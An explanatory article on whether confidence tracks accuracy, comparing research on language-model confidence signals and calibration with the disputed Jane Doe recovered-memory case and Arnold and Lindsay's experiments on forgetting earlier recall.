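# Confidence and accuracy in recalled facts: the Jane Doe case and language models

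## What it means for confidence to track accuracy

In memory research, confidence means how likely a person thinks their answer is to be correct. Researchers now also use the word for large language models, which are programs such as ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can answer questions from what they learned. A model can output an estimate of whether its answer is right, and researchers can also compute one from its behavior. For both people and models, the question is how much more likely a recalled fact is to be right when confidence in it is high.

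The Jane Doe case raised an old question in psychology, whether confidence in a memory tracks its accuracy. In 1995, a seventeen-year-old told a psychiatrist on videotape that she did not remember the abuse she had alleged at age six, then moments later said she remembered some of it. Psychologists have argued since over whether what she remembered was accurate and whether she had really been unable to recall it before.

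### Three judgements about one memory

Someone can correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia while wrongly believing both that she could never have named it before and that she learned it at school. Each of these three judgements needs its own evidence.

A confidence rating normally measures how sure a person is that an answer is correct. Pansky, Koriat and Goldsmith (2005), in *Eyewitness Recall and Testimony*, treat this judgement as a form of monitoring. A witness estimates the probability that the best answer that comes to mind is right, and volunteers the answer only if that probability passes a threshold, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. To check the judgement, a researcher needs to know only the true answer.

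A researcher can check someone's claim that they could or could not recall something before only against a record of the earlier attempt. Arnold and Lindsay (2002) created such a record in the laboratory in *Remembering remembering*. Participants studied words with two meanings, such as "palm", each beside a context word that fixed the meaning. On the first test, the cue was either that context word or a different one. On the second test, everyone got the original cue and judged whether they had recalled the word on the first test. People more often forgot an earlier success when the first cue had been the different one, which psychologists call the forgot-it-all-along effect. In a follow-up, *Remembrance of remembrance past*, Arnold and Lindsay also measured how confident people were in their mistaken judgements about earlier recall, which is distinct from their confidence in the word itself.

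Source monitoring is identifying where you learned something. Pansky and colleagues describe an extreme case of it failing. A rape victim identified the memory researcher Donald Thomson as her attacker, but he had been giving a live television interview at the time of the crime. She had apparently been watching it just before the attack, and she remembered his face well but connected it to the wrong event.

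### How a language model stores and produces a fact

Nearly all the research on language models' confidence concerns correctness. Part of the reason lies in how these models hold what they have learned.

A language model contains weights rather than a list of facts. These are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long string of numbers, and each layer adds to their values. Particular directions in the space of these numbers correspond to particular properties, which researchers call features.

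Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, traces an idealised example, the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays". One component, an attention head, copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". A second component, a feed-forward block, has two sets of weights, which are stored numbers. The first set detects both names and activates a feature for the man Michael Jordan. The second set multiplies that feature to activate features for playing basketball and for the Chicago Bulls. Another attention head carries these to the last word, "plays". In the simplest case, one large weight is the only link between the man and the sport.

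At that last position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "basketball" gets a high probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

Training can also create a wrong link, such as one between Jordan and the wrong team. On Beckmann's account, the model would retrieve the wrong team through the same multiplication as the right one, so fluency alone is weak evidence that a model's answer is true.

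Recall in real models is more complicated than in the example. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers that LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need to complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They replaced the activity of some layers with activity from the same prompt about Bill Gates and checked whether the model still produced "German" or switched to "English". For most facts, the model needed several layers but could do without others in between. It could usually also reach the answer through at least one other set of layers. Recall also differs between model families. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), recall in Qwen-based models depends mainly on early attention layers.

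A model therefore has no entry for Angela Merkel that someone could look up to see how well established it is. Associations of this kind also don't record which document they came from. The weights ordinarily stay fixed while a model is in use, so giving a correct answer doesn't change them. An earlier answer is available later only if the software includes it in the model's input.

### Four ways to obtain a model's confidence

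Researchers infer a model's confidence indirectly because its weights contain no label for certainty that anyone can simply read. They have many methods for doing this (*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 of them on medical consultations), but nearly all use one of four signals.

Token probability comes directly from the process above. If a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.8 and then gives "Bulls" 0.95, the two-token answer has a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) notes that such numbers describe the next token, not whether the answer is true. A model may divide its probability among "Chicago Bulls", "the Bulls" and "Bulls", so that each gets a low probability even though all three mean the same thing. Most deployed models also do not expose their token probabilities, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran,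 Conmy and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Sampling agreement needs no such access. The researcher asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how many answers match. The measure is coarse, since three extra samples allow only four values, from no agreement to full agreement. A more serious weakness is that a model can repeat the same wrong answer. If a wrong association is stored in the weights, asking again will often retrieve it again. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) drew three extra answers to each of 99 trivia questions. Four of DeepSeek Flash's nine wrong answers matched all three extra samples, as did two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

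Verbalised confidence is confidence that a model states in its output, as a number or in words such as "almost certain". It works with any model that produces text, so it is the signal ordinary users see. But the stated number is a string of generated tokens, so the wording of the request can change it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked small Qwen2.5 models for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one. Rank correlations between the formats ran from −0.07 to 0.25. Under that scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet the models passed 27% of the time when their stated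 number was 90 or more. Those models have at most 7 billion parameters (weights), and the instability may be much smaller in stronger ones. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request to DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5 while holding the answers fixed, the scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average.

The meaning of a confidence estimate also depends on when it is made. Before answering, a model can estimate only how often it would get such a question right, but afterwards it can take the particular answer into account. Finlay and colleagues train the two estimates separately for this reason. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* draws a similar distinction in people, between confidence in a choice already made and the "feeling of knowing", a forecast that one will be able to retrieve something later, and warns against using the two interchangeably.

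The remaining signal is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read information from the model's internal activations. Probes sometimes do better than the model's stated confidence. For models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes probes that separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well on questions where stated confidence was close to useless. A probe's success can be hard to interpret, though. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether repeated answers would disagree, which is not quite the same as whether an answer is right. In nine of eleven comparisons on factual questions, the probe at the earliest layer where it worked did no better than a classifier given only the words of the question, so it may have learned only which questions look hard.

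### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers can test whether any confidence signal tracks accuracy in two ways. The first is calibration, which is how closely confidence matches results. If a signal is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers with 70% confidence are correct. Researchers compute calibration error by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

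Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the share of bets won by someone who repeatedly draws one correct and one wrong answer at random and bets that the correct one has the higher confidence. A tie counts as half a win. Random confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

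Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, and 45 of them are correct. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence, and 20 are correct. Its overall accuracy is 65%, and its mean confidence is 78%. Accuracy is 75% in the 90% group, a gap of 0.15, and 50% in the 60% group, a gap of 0.10. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives a calibration error of 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.13.

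To calculate the AUROC, we pair each of the 65 correct answers with each of the 35 wrong ones, which gives 2,275 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 20 = 900 pairs, and the two are tied in 45 × 15 + 20 × 20 = 1,075. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (900 + 537.5) / 2,275, or about 0.63. Real figures can be similar. Kumaran and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 for the stated confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B, mainly on trivia questions.

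For this model, high confidence raises the chance that an answer is right from 65% to 75%. Someone who took the 90% at face value would expect a rise of 25 percentage points, not 10.

Suppose a second model is also right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its correct and incorrect answers all get the same confidence. Its confidence scores therefore can't be used to identify its errors.

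A third case helps show how the two measures differ. It keeps the first model's answers but changes 90% confidence to 75% and 60% to 50%. The table adds the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), where lower is better.

| Confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.230 |
| 75% or 50% (relabelled) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.213 |
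| Always 65% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.228 |

Relabelling eliminated the calibration error and left the AUROC unchanged. Anyone with enough past answers to compare against can fix calibration this way, but relabelling cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones if the original signal didn't. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and here the uninformative model scores slightly better than the original.

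Discrimination also makes abstention worthwhile. If the first model withholds its 40 less confident answers, its accuracy on the rest rises to 75%, but 20 of the withheld answers were correct. Pansky and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for human witnesses. A witness with perfect discrimination could withhold every error without losing any correct answers, but withholding answers hardly improves accuracy when discrimination is poor.

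Psychologists made this distinction long before language models. In *How to measure metacognition* (2014), Fleming and Lau call discrimination "sensitivity" and the overall tendency towards high or low confidence "bias", and warn that researchers often conflate them. A shy person may give every answer a low confidence rating and still have a good private sense of which ones are right. Fleming and Lau also note that sensitivity tends to be higher on easy tasks than on hard ones. This applies to models too, so a difference in AUROC between two models may partly reflect how many questions each can answer. One remedy for people is to compare their sensitivity with that of an ideal judge who performs the task equally well.

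How well confidence tracks accuracy also depends on whether one compares answers from the same person or from different people. A witness's more confident statements can be more accurate than her less confident ones, but a confident witness may be no more reliable than a hesitant one. Pansky and colleagues report roughly this pattern, with correlations between confidence and accuracy that are moderate to strong within a person and generally weak between people.

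Some real signals resemble the always-65% model, though less extremely. Ghosh and colleagues compared signals on 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence had about half the calibration error of sampling agreement (0.033 against 0.068) because its values stayed near the average. Sampling agreement had the better Brier score and twice the resolution, which measures how far accuracy in each confidence group departs from the overall accuracy. Calibration error also depends on how the answers are grouped. For the probe, it was 0.034 with ten groups and 0.050 with fifteen.

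Meyer and colleagues found the opposite order, with AUROCs for stated confidence of 0.96 on DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 on Sonnet 5, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for sampling agreement. They used different models from Ghosh and colleagues, and three extra samples instead of ten. Their test had only eight or nine errors per model, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the two studies give good reason not to assume that one signal is always best.

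Errors in the answer key also affect all of these measures. If the key marks a correct, highly confident answer wrong, the answer looks overconfident. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that the automatic scoring had marked wrong and found seven that were right. In one case, the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct.

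## The Jane Doe case report

Jane Doe's parents first separated when she was eight months old, and they fought over custody of her for years. Loftus and Guyer (2002), in *Who Abused Jane Doe?*, reconstructed the dispute from court files. Both are psychologists who had testified in court about false allegations of abuse, and they approached the case as sceptics. They found that courts had held each parent in contempt for blocking the other's visits, and that the mother had spent two months in jail for welfare fraud. In 1982 the father took the girl to two hospitals on the same day. Doctors at both noted what looked like old burns on her feet and left hand, and the father accused the mother of burning her on a stove. In December 1983, the month her father remarried, Jane Doe told her new stepmother that her mother had sexually abused her at bath time.

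Child protection workers in the mother's county looked into the allegations and recommended no action. The father then took the allegations to a court eighty miles away, a move that an appeal judge later called "blatant forum shopping". Two professionals who saw the girl early in 1984 disagreed. A social worker believed her and thought her symptoms fitted post-traumatic stress. A clinical psychologist, who interviewed the whole family under a court order, thought some documents pointed to abuse of some kind, but he couldn't tell whether the mother had abused the girl or the father had imagined it and passed the idea on to his daughter.

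The court appointed a psychiatrist, David Corwin, to evaluate the allegations. He videotaped three interviews with Jane Doe in 1984, when she was six. In each one, she said her mother had abused her in the bath. She said it had happened many times and that nobody had told her to say so. Corwin concluded that the mother had abused her physically and sexually. The court gave the father custody and ended the mother's visits.

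### The 1995 interview and the 1997 paper

Corwin and Jane Doe met again eleven years later, and accounts differ on why. Loftus and Guyer write that Corwin got in touch because he wondered what she remembered. Putnam (2014), in *Jane Doe*, describes the meeting as a discussion of consent. Corwin had been using the tapes in teaching and had renewed the family's permission as Jane grew up. She told him she couldn't recall the abuse itself and asked to see the tapes. By October 1995 she was seventeen and living with a foster family. Her father had died the year before, and she was back in touch with her mother, who denied everything. Her foster mother and a therapist sat in on the interview.

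In *Taus v. Loftus* (2007), the Supreme Court of California quotes the transcript at length. Before seeing the tapes, Jane Doe said she remembered making the allegations but was troubled by "the memory of if what I said was true". She could describe the room where Corwin had interviewed her. She remembered accusing her mother of burning her feet, but not whether that was how they had been burned.

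Corwin then asked if she remembered anything about possible sexual abuse. She said she remembered only that it had been part of the accusation, then added, "but I don't remember anything — wait a minute, yeah, I do."

She started to cry. She said she had accused her mother of taking photographs of her and her brother and selling them, and of hurting her in the bath. Corwin asked whether she remembered saying these things or experiencing them. She remembered making the accusation about the photographs, but she remembered both making the accusation about the bath and the event itself. She recalled a single occasion and didn't know whether her mother had hurt her on purpose or by accident. She said this was the first time she had remembered it since she was six.

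Corwin then showed her the 1984 tapes. When the interview resumed after a long break, she said the tapes had strengthened her belief that her mother had abused her, because the girl on the screen did not seem to be making it up. She was also relieved that she no longer had to wonder whether her father had lied to her.

Corwin and his colleague Erna Olafson published the case in 1997 in the journal *Child Maltreatment*, calling it the "videotaped discovery of a reportedly unrecallable memory". They printed transcripts of both sets of interviews and discussed several differences between them. They concluded that the core of what she recalled at seventeen was "true to her earlier disclosures". They also suggested that, if the memory really had been unavailable, seeing Corwin again might have helped bring it back. APSAC, the professional society behind the journal, shares the paper with Jane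 Doe's agreement on its page *Jane Doe Case Report Articles*, which also lists six commentaries on the paper by other psychologists and psychiatrists.

### Had she been unable to remember it?

The claim that the memory had been "unrecallable" rested on Jane Doe's own report. She had told Corwin before they met that she couldn't recall the abuse, and she said so again on the tape. Nobody had tested her memory at intervals over those eleven years, so there was no record to check her report against.

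Loftus and Guyer found two people who had lived with Jane Doe during that time. Her stepmother told them, "She always remembered it", though at times the girl had not wanted to talk about it. The stepmother said their conversations took place when the girl was between four and nine. Her foster mother said that she and Jane Doe had often discussed the allegations in the period before the 1995 interview. Loftus and Guyer take this as evidence against "massive repression", the theory that the mind can shut a traumatic experience out of awareness completely.

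The two women's accounts are not equally relevant to the question. The foster mother mostly described a teenager wondering whether something she had once said was true. She remembered Jane Doe asking, "What if I just said it?" That fits what Jane Doe told Corwin, that she remembered the accusation but not the event. Jane Doe never claimed to have forgotten the allegations, so frequent talk about them would not contradict her account.

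The stepmother's account is harder to reconcile with the tape. If the girl was still describing the event itself at eight or nine, then she was wrong at seventeen to say she had not remembered it since she was six. She would have forgotten that she had remembered it later, as Arnold and Lindsay's participants forgot their earlier remembering in the laboratory (the forgot-it-all-along effect). She could still have lost the memory at some point in the eight years that followed. The stepmother was recalling conversations from at least ten years earlier, and she openly despised the mother.

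The speed of the change on the tape doesn't do much to show whether Jane Doe could have recalled the memory earlier, either. She went from "no" to "yes" within a sentence, with nothing new to prompt her except a question. Perhaps she could have recalled the memory for years but had rarely tried. But Corwin was the man she had told at six, so hearing the question from him may have been a far stronger cue than anything she met at home. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have had to ask her the same question earlier, in other circumstances, and keep a record of her answers.

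### Was the memory accurate?

The 1984 tapes preserve what Jane Doe said at six, so they make it possible to compare her two accounts.

| | Age six, 1984 | Age seventeen, before seeing the tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Baths given by her mother | The same |
| Number of occasions | More than twenty | One |
| Pain | It hurt | The pain is most of what she recalls |
| Mother's intent | Her mother warned her not to tell | Unsure whether it was deliberate |
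| Burned feet | Her mother burned them | Remembers the accusation, not the event |
| Photographs | No documented accusation | Remembers accusing her mother of taking and selling them |

Putnam, in his 1997 commentary, saw a "high degree of similarity" between the accounts. Ulric Neisser, a cognitive psychologist and the most sceptical of the commentators, thought the memory had changed dramatically. According to Loftus and Guyer, he argued that Jane at six described repeated events, while at seventeen she pictured one brief and extremely painful moment. Neisser thought this single scene might represent a long series of unpleasant but fairly ordinary baths. But elsewhere in the same commentary he called the bathtub episodes with the mother "clear examples of abusive behavior".

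Putnam and Neisser disagree partly about how much detail has to match. Both versions have the same setting, person and pain, but they differ in the number of occasions.

Even a perfect match between Jane Doe's accounts at six and seventeen would not have shown that she remembered the event itself. She remembered the accusation, and before Corwin played her anything, she told him that she knew what was said on the tape. Someone in her position could give a similar account either by recalling the event or by forming a vivid image from the accusation and mistaking it for a memory. Stephen Lindsay, who later ran the experiments with Arnold, raised the second possibility in his commentary. The comparison can show that her accounts were consistent, but consistency is evidence of accuracy only if the original statement was true.

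#### The photographs

Neisser called the memory of the photographs "entirely false". Loftus and Guyer agree that the photographs probably never existed. The mother denied taking any, the brother denied posing for them, and Loftus and Guyer found no mention of such an accusation in any document from the time.

But Jane Doe had told Corwin that she remembered *saying* this about her mother, and did not claim to remember posing. The stepmother told Loftus and Guyer that the girl had said it and had described posing with her brother while their mother took pictures. If the stepmother was right, Jane Doe correctly remembered making an accusation that may have been false.

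Loftus and Guyer suspect that the stepmother came up with the story and passed it on to the child. In that case, Jane Doe may have repeated it at the time, or may only have heard it and later remembered it as something she had said. The second would be a source-monitoring error. The stepmother is a poor witness on this point, since she also said that the police had found out about the pictures, and then that she wasn't sure they had ever found any.

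### From doubt to certainty

Nobody asked Jane Doe to rate her confidence before or after she saw the tapes. The fullest description of how it changed comes from her foster mother, who spoke to Loftus and Guyer years later. By her account, Jane Doe at first believed the abuse had happened and hated her mother for it, but began to doubt it after they met again. She wondered whether her father had put her up to the accusation, but also told herself that she wouldn't have made it if it weren't true. When she saw the tapes, she held her head and screamed that her mother had done it and that she could see it. Soon afterwards she phoned her mother, accused her and broke off contact.

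On camera she was more measured. "I have to believe that to some extent my mom did hurt me", she said after watching. She reached this conclusion by reasoning about the girl on the screen, who did not look as if she was making things up and, as far as Jane Doe could see, had no reason to tell an outright lie.

That reasoning overlooks the possibility that a child is sincere but mistaken. Loftus and Guyer point out that nobody had explained to Jane that a six-year-old may come to believe something adults have suggested. She already knew what she had alleged, so the tapes gave her little new information about what had happened in the bath. They did show her how she had looked and sounded. Her manner should have made the abuse seem more likely to her only if children who believe a suggested story usually seem less sincere than children who describe real events, and how much more likely would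 depend on the size of that difference.

The experts who watched the tapes reasoned similarly. Paul Ekman, a leading authority on detecting lies from facial expressions, wrote that the six-year-old's quick, spontaneous replies "allow us to have confidence in the truthfulness" of what she said. He had yet to see anyone watch the moment of recall without a tear in their eye. Putnam found her genuine and believable, and thought it was safe to accept her reports as truthful because Corwin knew the danger of leading questions.

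The psychologist who saw Jane Doe in February 1984, some months before Corwin did, formed a different impression. He wrote to the judge that she had told her story so many times that "she now sounds mechanical". A practised story can come out quickly, so Ekman and the psychologist may have been describing the same fluency, from which neither man could tell whether the story was true.

Jonathan Schooler, an experimental psychologist, was impressed that Jane Doe had told a consistent story to two psychological evaluators, a police investigator, her therapist and Corwin. He also mentioned her earnestness and how sincerely she gave her "Brownie Oath" to tell the truth. But her tellings of the story were not independent of each other, and a child who has learned a false account may also repeat it consistently.

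These quotations come from Loftus and Guyer, who chose them to criticise them. The selection makes Schooler sound surer than he was. In the abstract of *Reflections on a memory discovery* (Schooler, 1997), he accepts that the memory seems to correspond to real abuse, but leaves open what kind of forgetting preceded it and whether all of it was accurate. He also worries that the video's drama could distract viewers from discrepancies and other explanations.

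Lindsay was also cautious. He wrote that nobody was in a position to know whether the childhood reports were accurate, and he called the foundation for his own belief "somewhat shaky". He still leaned towards thinking the abuse had happened, in part because he had "the feeling" that the recovered memory was powerful and essentially accurate. Scientists rarely admit in print to relying on a feeling, and his admission shows how much the emotion in the recording influenced even a viewer who had listed the reasons for caution.

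Loftus and Guyer answer that Ekman could be right about the emotion but wrong about the memory, because people who believe that aliens abducted them also give detailed and moving accounts. Loftus and Guyer add that clinicians are not especially reliable judges of whether an adult is telling the truth, citing research that is partly Ekman's own.

### The case against the abuse finding

Corwin had disguised the family in print, but the tapes he showed at professional meetings included Jane Doe's real first name and the name of a city. Loftus and Guyer used these to find a published appeal ruling, then her father's identity, and then the court files. They or their assistant spoke to her mother, brother, stepmother, foster mother and a family friend. Loftus and Guyer decided not to approach Jane Doe herself because they thought that contact might upset her and that her beliefs might by then be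 too contaminated to shed light on the case.

They mainly object to what Corwin and Olafson left out. The 1997 paper mentioned that the mother had gone to jail, but not that a court had sentenced the father to fifteen days for defying visitation orders. It also omitted that child protection workers in the mother's county had recommended no action and that the court-ordered psychologist had been unconvinced. The brother said that the father had beaten him and that the mother had never abused his sister.

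The burned feet had seemed the best physical evidence of mistreatment. Loftus and Guyer learned that Jane Doe had a fungal condition that made her skin blister and peel. The doctor who had run one of the emergency departments told them that nobody can tell from healing skin whether a burn, an infection or a drug reaction caused the damage. The foster mother said that she and Jane Doe had once checked the mother's stove, expecting the electric coils described in the allegation, and found a gas stove. But more than ten years had passed by then, and Loftus and Guyer do not show that it was the same stove. Doubts about the burns weaken the general case against the mother, but they are little help in determining what happened in the bath.

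Loftus and Guyer's alternative explanation centres on the stepmother. She told them that "the sexual angle" was how she and the father had got the girl away from her mother, and that they had been "building a case against this woman". Loftus and Guyer suggest that she may have misread an innocent description of being washed, asked the child leading questions and so produced the allegation. According to records from the period, she was the first person to hear it, which fits this explanation. But she also insisted that the abuse was real and that they had proved it, and someone who sincerely believed that might also talk of building a case. Loftus and Guyer call their explanation "equally plausible" and concede that a recommendation of no action doesn't mean there was no abuse.

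Nearly every witness in the file had a stake in the answer. The mother, brother and family friend were on one side of the custody dispute, and the father and stepmother were on the other. Nobody outside the family saw what happened.

### The replies

Olafson answered in 2014 with *A Review and Correction of the Errors in Loftus and Guyer*. She argues that the two articles get so many checkable facts wrong that readers should also doubt the facts they can't check. She also notes that Loftus and Guyer published in a magazine, *Skeptical Inquirer*, without peer review, and that Loftus corrected some of the errors in a later paper without acknowledging them. Putnam gives the example of Loftus and Guyer writing that they learned the month of the father's death from the 1997 paper, which says only that he had died the previous year.

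Misstating the source of a date doesn't change what the emergency doctor said about healing skin. Olafson's argument is stronger against the interviews with the stepmother and foster mother, because readers have little besides Loftus and Guyer's report of those conversations, and the evidence on earlier recall depends on that report. Olafson is not neutral, since she co-wrote the paper that Loftus and Guyer criticized.

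Corwin also denied ever claiming that the case was proof of repressed and reliably recovered memory, a belief Loftus and Guyer had attributed to him and Olafson. The wording of the 1997 paper mostly supports him. Its title includes the word "reportedly", and its discussion of why the memory returned begins by assuming that the memory had been unavailable. But Corwin did treat the abuse as established, and others used the case less carefully. Loftus and Guyer cite a 1999 review by supporters of recovered memory that called it a good example of forgetting and later recovering a corroborated memory, and they report that expert witnesses presented it in court as concrete proof.

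Jane Doe's own account, given in 2014 in *Published Case Reports*, is mainly about confidentiality. She had believed that taking part in a case report would leave her anonymous, but then learned that a well-known memory researcher had hired a private investigator to find her. According to Berbner (2023), a journalist who interviewed her, she found out when an old friend told her a detective had rung the doorbell asking about her. Cheit (2014), in *Research Ethics and Case Studies in Psychology*, examines and rejects all the defences that Loftus and Guyer offered for their methods. In his view, the investigation met the standards of neither oral history nor ethical journalism.

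Jane Doe sued Loftus, Guyer and others in 2003, chiefly for invasion of privacy and defamation. In 2007 the Supreme Court of California allowed only one of the claims before it to proceed, that Loftus had misrepresented herself to obtain private information. The court did not rule on whether the abuse had happened. The two sides then settled. Putnam reports that the litigation ended Jane Doe's career as a naval officer and left her bankrupt.

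### What one case can show

Putnam explains the intensity of the dispute by comparing the case to a black swan, which is enough on its own to refute the claim that all swans are white. A single genuine instance of someone losing and regaining an accurate memory of abuse would likewise prove that it can happen, and researchers could then ask how often and under what conditions.

The logic is sound, but it needs a confirmed instance. Jane Doe's case would be one only if the abuse happened, she was unable to recall it for some time, and she later remembered the event itself rather than the accusation. The tapes confirm none of these. They are a very good record of what she alleged as a child in 1984 and how she spoke about it at seventeen in 1995, and a case report is a good way to bring such a moment to other researchers' attention. Loftus and Guyer think case studies should mostly supply hypotheses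 to test. Putnam values them more highly, but he also wants their facts checked independently.

The same gap limits what sceptics can take from the case. Nobody has established that Jane Doe became certain of something false, so the case can't show that her confidence was misplaced. Her mother may have abused her, in which case her certainty after the tapes was correct, even if the tapes were a weak reason for it. The case can show that neither her confidence nor that of the experts who watched her could settle what had happened, because she could have cried and felt the same conviction whether or not the abuse took place.

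## Experiments on remembering that one has remembered

*Taking the middle line* (Schooler, Bendiksen and Ambadar, 1997) describes two women whose reports of having forgotten abuse, like Jane Doe's, conflicted with another person's account. Each woman felt that a long-lost memory of childhood sexual abuse had suddenly come back, but someone close to her said she had talked about the abuse during the years when she believed she had no memory of it.

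*Have I Remembered this Before* (Arnold, 2001) gives more detail about one of the women, TW. A family friend fondled TW when she was nine, and she told her mother soon afterwards. At 24 she remembered it vividly and with great emotion. She was convinced that she had not remembered it since telling her mother, and was shocked to learn that she had told her former husband about it several times. He said that she had been matter-of-fact about it. There is also some evidence that she thought of the incident as awkward or uncomfortable when she was nine, but as sexual abuse when she was 24.

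Schooler and colleagues suggested that this change explains her mistake. Remembering an assault may feel so unlike remembering an awkward moment that the person doesn't recall the earlier occasions and concludes that there were none. They called this the "forgot-it-all-along effect", after the "knew-it-all-along" effect, in which people who have just learned an answer overestimate how much they knew before.

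Two cases can't establish the explanation. TW's former husband was relying on his own memory, and even if he was right, a lot had changed in TW's life besides how she understood the event. To test the explanation, a researcher has to change how a person thinks about something between one recall and the next, and keep everything else the same.

### Recalling "palm" twice

Arnold and Lindsay did this with words that have two meanings. In their first experiment, 24 students studied more than a hundred of these words. A student who saw "palm" beside "hand" said both words aloud, then read out a sentence about swatting a fly with the palm of the hand.

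The first test followed immediately and covered two thirds of the words. Students saw the cue ("hand" or "tree" in this example) and the first and last letters of the word. They were to answer only if they remembered the word from the list, and to say "pass" if they were guessing.

After a five-minute break, students took a second test on all the words, always with the original cue. As they judged whether they had recalled each word on the first test, the experimenter reminded them several times that the question was about their own recall, not whether they had seen the cue before.

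Arnold and Lindsay looked at words that a student had recalled on both tests. Students remembered having recalled 81% of these words on the first test when the cue had been the same on both tests, and 54% when it had been different. They also claimed to have recalled 10% of the words that were not on the first test.

Students had recalled fewer words with the different cue (77% against 91%). Perhaps those recalls were vaguer and were forgotten for that reason, rather than because the cue changed between tests. To check this, the second experiment varied the cue on both tests. When the first cue was the studied word, students remembered 83% of their earlier recalls if they saw that cue again, but 70% if the second cue pointed to the other meaning. When the first cue pointed to the other meaning, they remembered 79% if they saw it again, but only 60% if the second cue was the studied word.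 Changing the cue therefore made students more likely to forget their earlier recalls, whichever cue came first. Vagueness may also contribute, because recalls made with the studied cue were remembered slightly better overall (76% against 70%).

Another possible objection is that a student who recalled "palm" as a tree is, in a sense, right to deny having recalled the palm of a hand. Arnold and Lindsay's third experiment therefore kept the meaning fixed and changed only the scene. One sentence described swatting a fly with a palm, and the other described a fortune teller tracing the lifeline on a palm. The twelve students remembered 93% of their earlier recalls when the sentence was the same and 63% when it was different.

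Students might still have ignored the instructions and judged only whether they had seen the cue before. In the fourth experiment, they took the first test without cues, writing down as many words as they could. Context words appeared only on the second test, so every cue was equally new. Students remembered 86% of their earlier recalls when the cue fitted the meaning they had studied and 77% when it didn't. Arnold and Lindsay had expected a smaller gap than in the other experiments, because words people can recall without cues are memorable and cue familiarity could no longer contribute. Cue familiarity may well have caused part of the larger gap in those experiments.

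### What a denial is worth

We can use these rates to calculate how often someone who says "I had not recalled this before" is right. Suppose a student is asked about 100 words that she recalled earlier with the same cue and 100 that she had no chance to recall. At the rates from the first experiment, she will deny having recalled 19 of the first hundred and 90 of the second, so 90 of her 109 denials (83%) will be right. If the cue changed, she will wrongly deny 46 earlier recalls instead of 19, and only 90 of her 136 denials (66%) will be right.

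The table shows the results of the same calculation for all four experiments. The results for the second experiment come from the conditions in which the final cue was the studied word.

| Experiment | Earlier recalls remembered: same / different cue | False claims of earlier recall | Denials that are right: same / different cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Meaning changed | 81% / 54% | 10% | 83% / 66% |
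| 2. Meaning changed | 83% / 60% | 8% | 84% / 70% |
| 3. Only the scene changed | 93% / 63% | 3% | 93% / 72% |
| 4. First test without cues | 86% / 77% | 6–7% | 87% / 80% |

Claims to have recalled something earlier are more reliable than denials. In the first experiment, again assuming that an earlier recall was as likely as not, a "yes" is right 89% of the time when the cues match and 84% when they differ. People missed earlier recalls far more often than they invented them, so a change of cue reduces the accuracy of denials more than that of claims.

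The percentages depend on the starting odds. In the first experiment, a denial multiplies the odds that there was no earlier recall by about five when the cues match, and by about two when they differ. Suppose other evidence, such as a relative's testimony, already makes it three times as likely as not that a woman recalled an event earlier. If she now thinks of the event differently and denies having recalled it before, her denial has only a 39% chance of being right. The denial makes an earlier recall less likely than it was, but still more likely than not.

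Errors don't always go in this direction. Students in these experiments were told to say "yes" only if they remembered recalling the word, which encourages denials, and they took the second test within minutes of the first. Arnold describes an experiment by Joslyn, Loftus and colleagues in which people read a passage, answered questions about a day later, and answered them again after six weeks. They sometimes forgot that they had given an answer before, but they also often claimed to have remembered an answer earlier when they had not. The false-claim rate of 10% or less may therefore be too low for longer delays. A higher rate would make denials slightly less reliable and claims much less reliable.

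#### Remembering a failure

A student who doesn't remember recalling a word may think it never came up on the first test, or that it did and she failed to recall it. Arnold's fifth experiment let students choose either answer. When the cue had changed and students forgot that they had recalled a word, they said 91% of the time that it hadn't come up.

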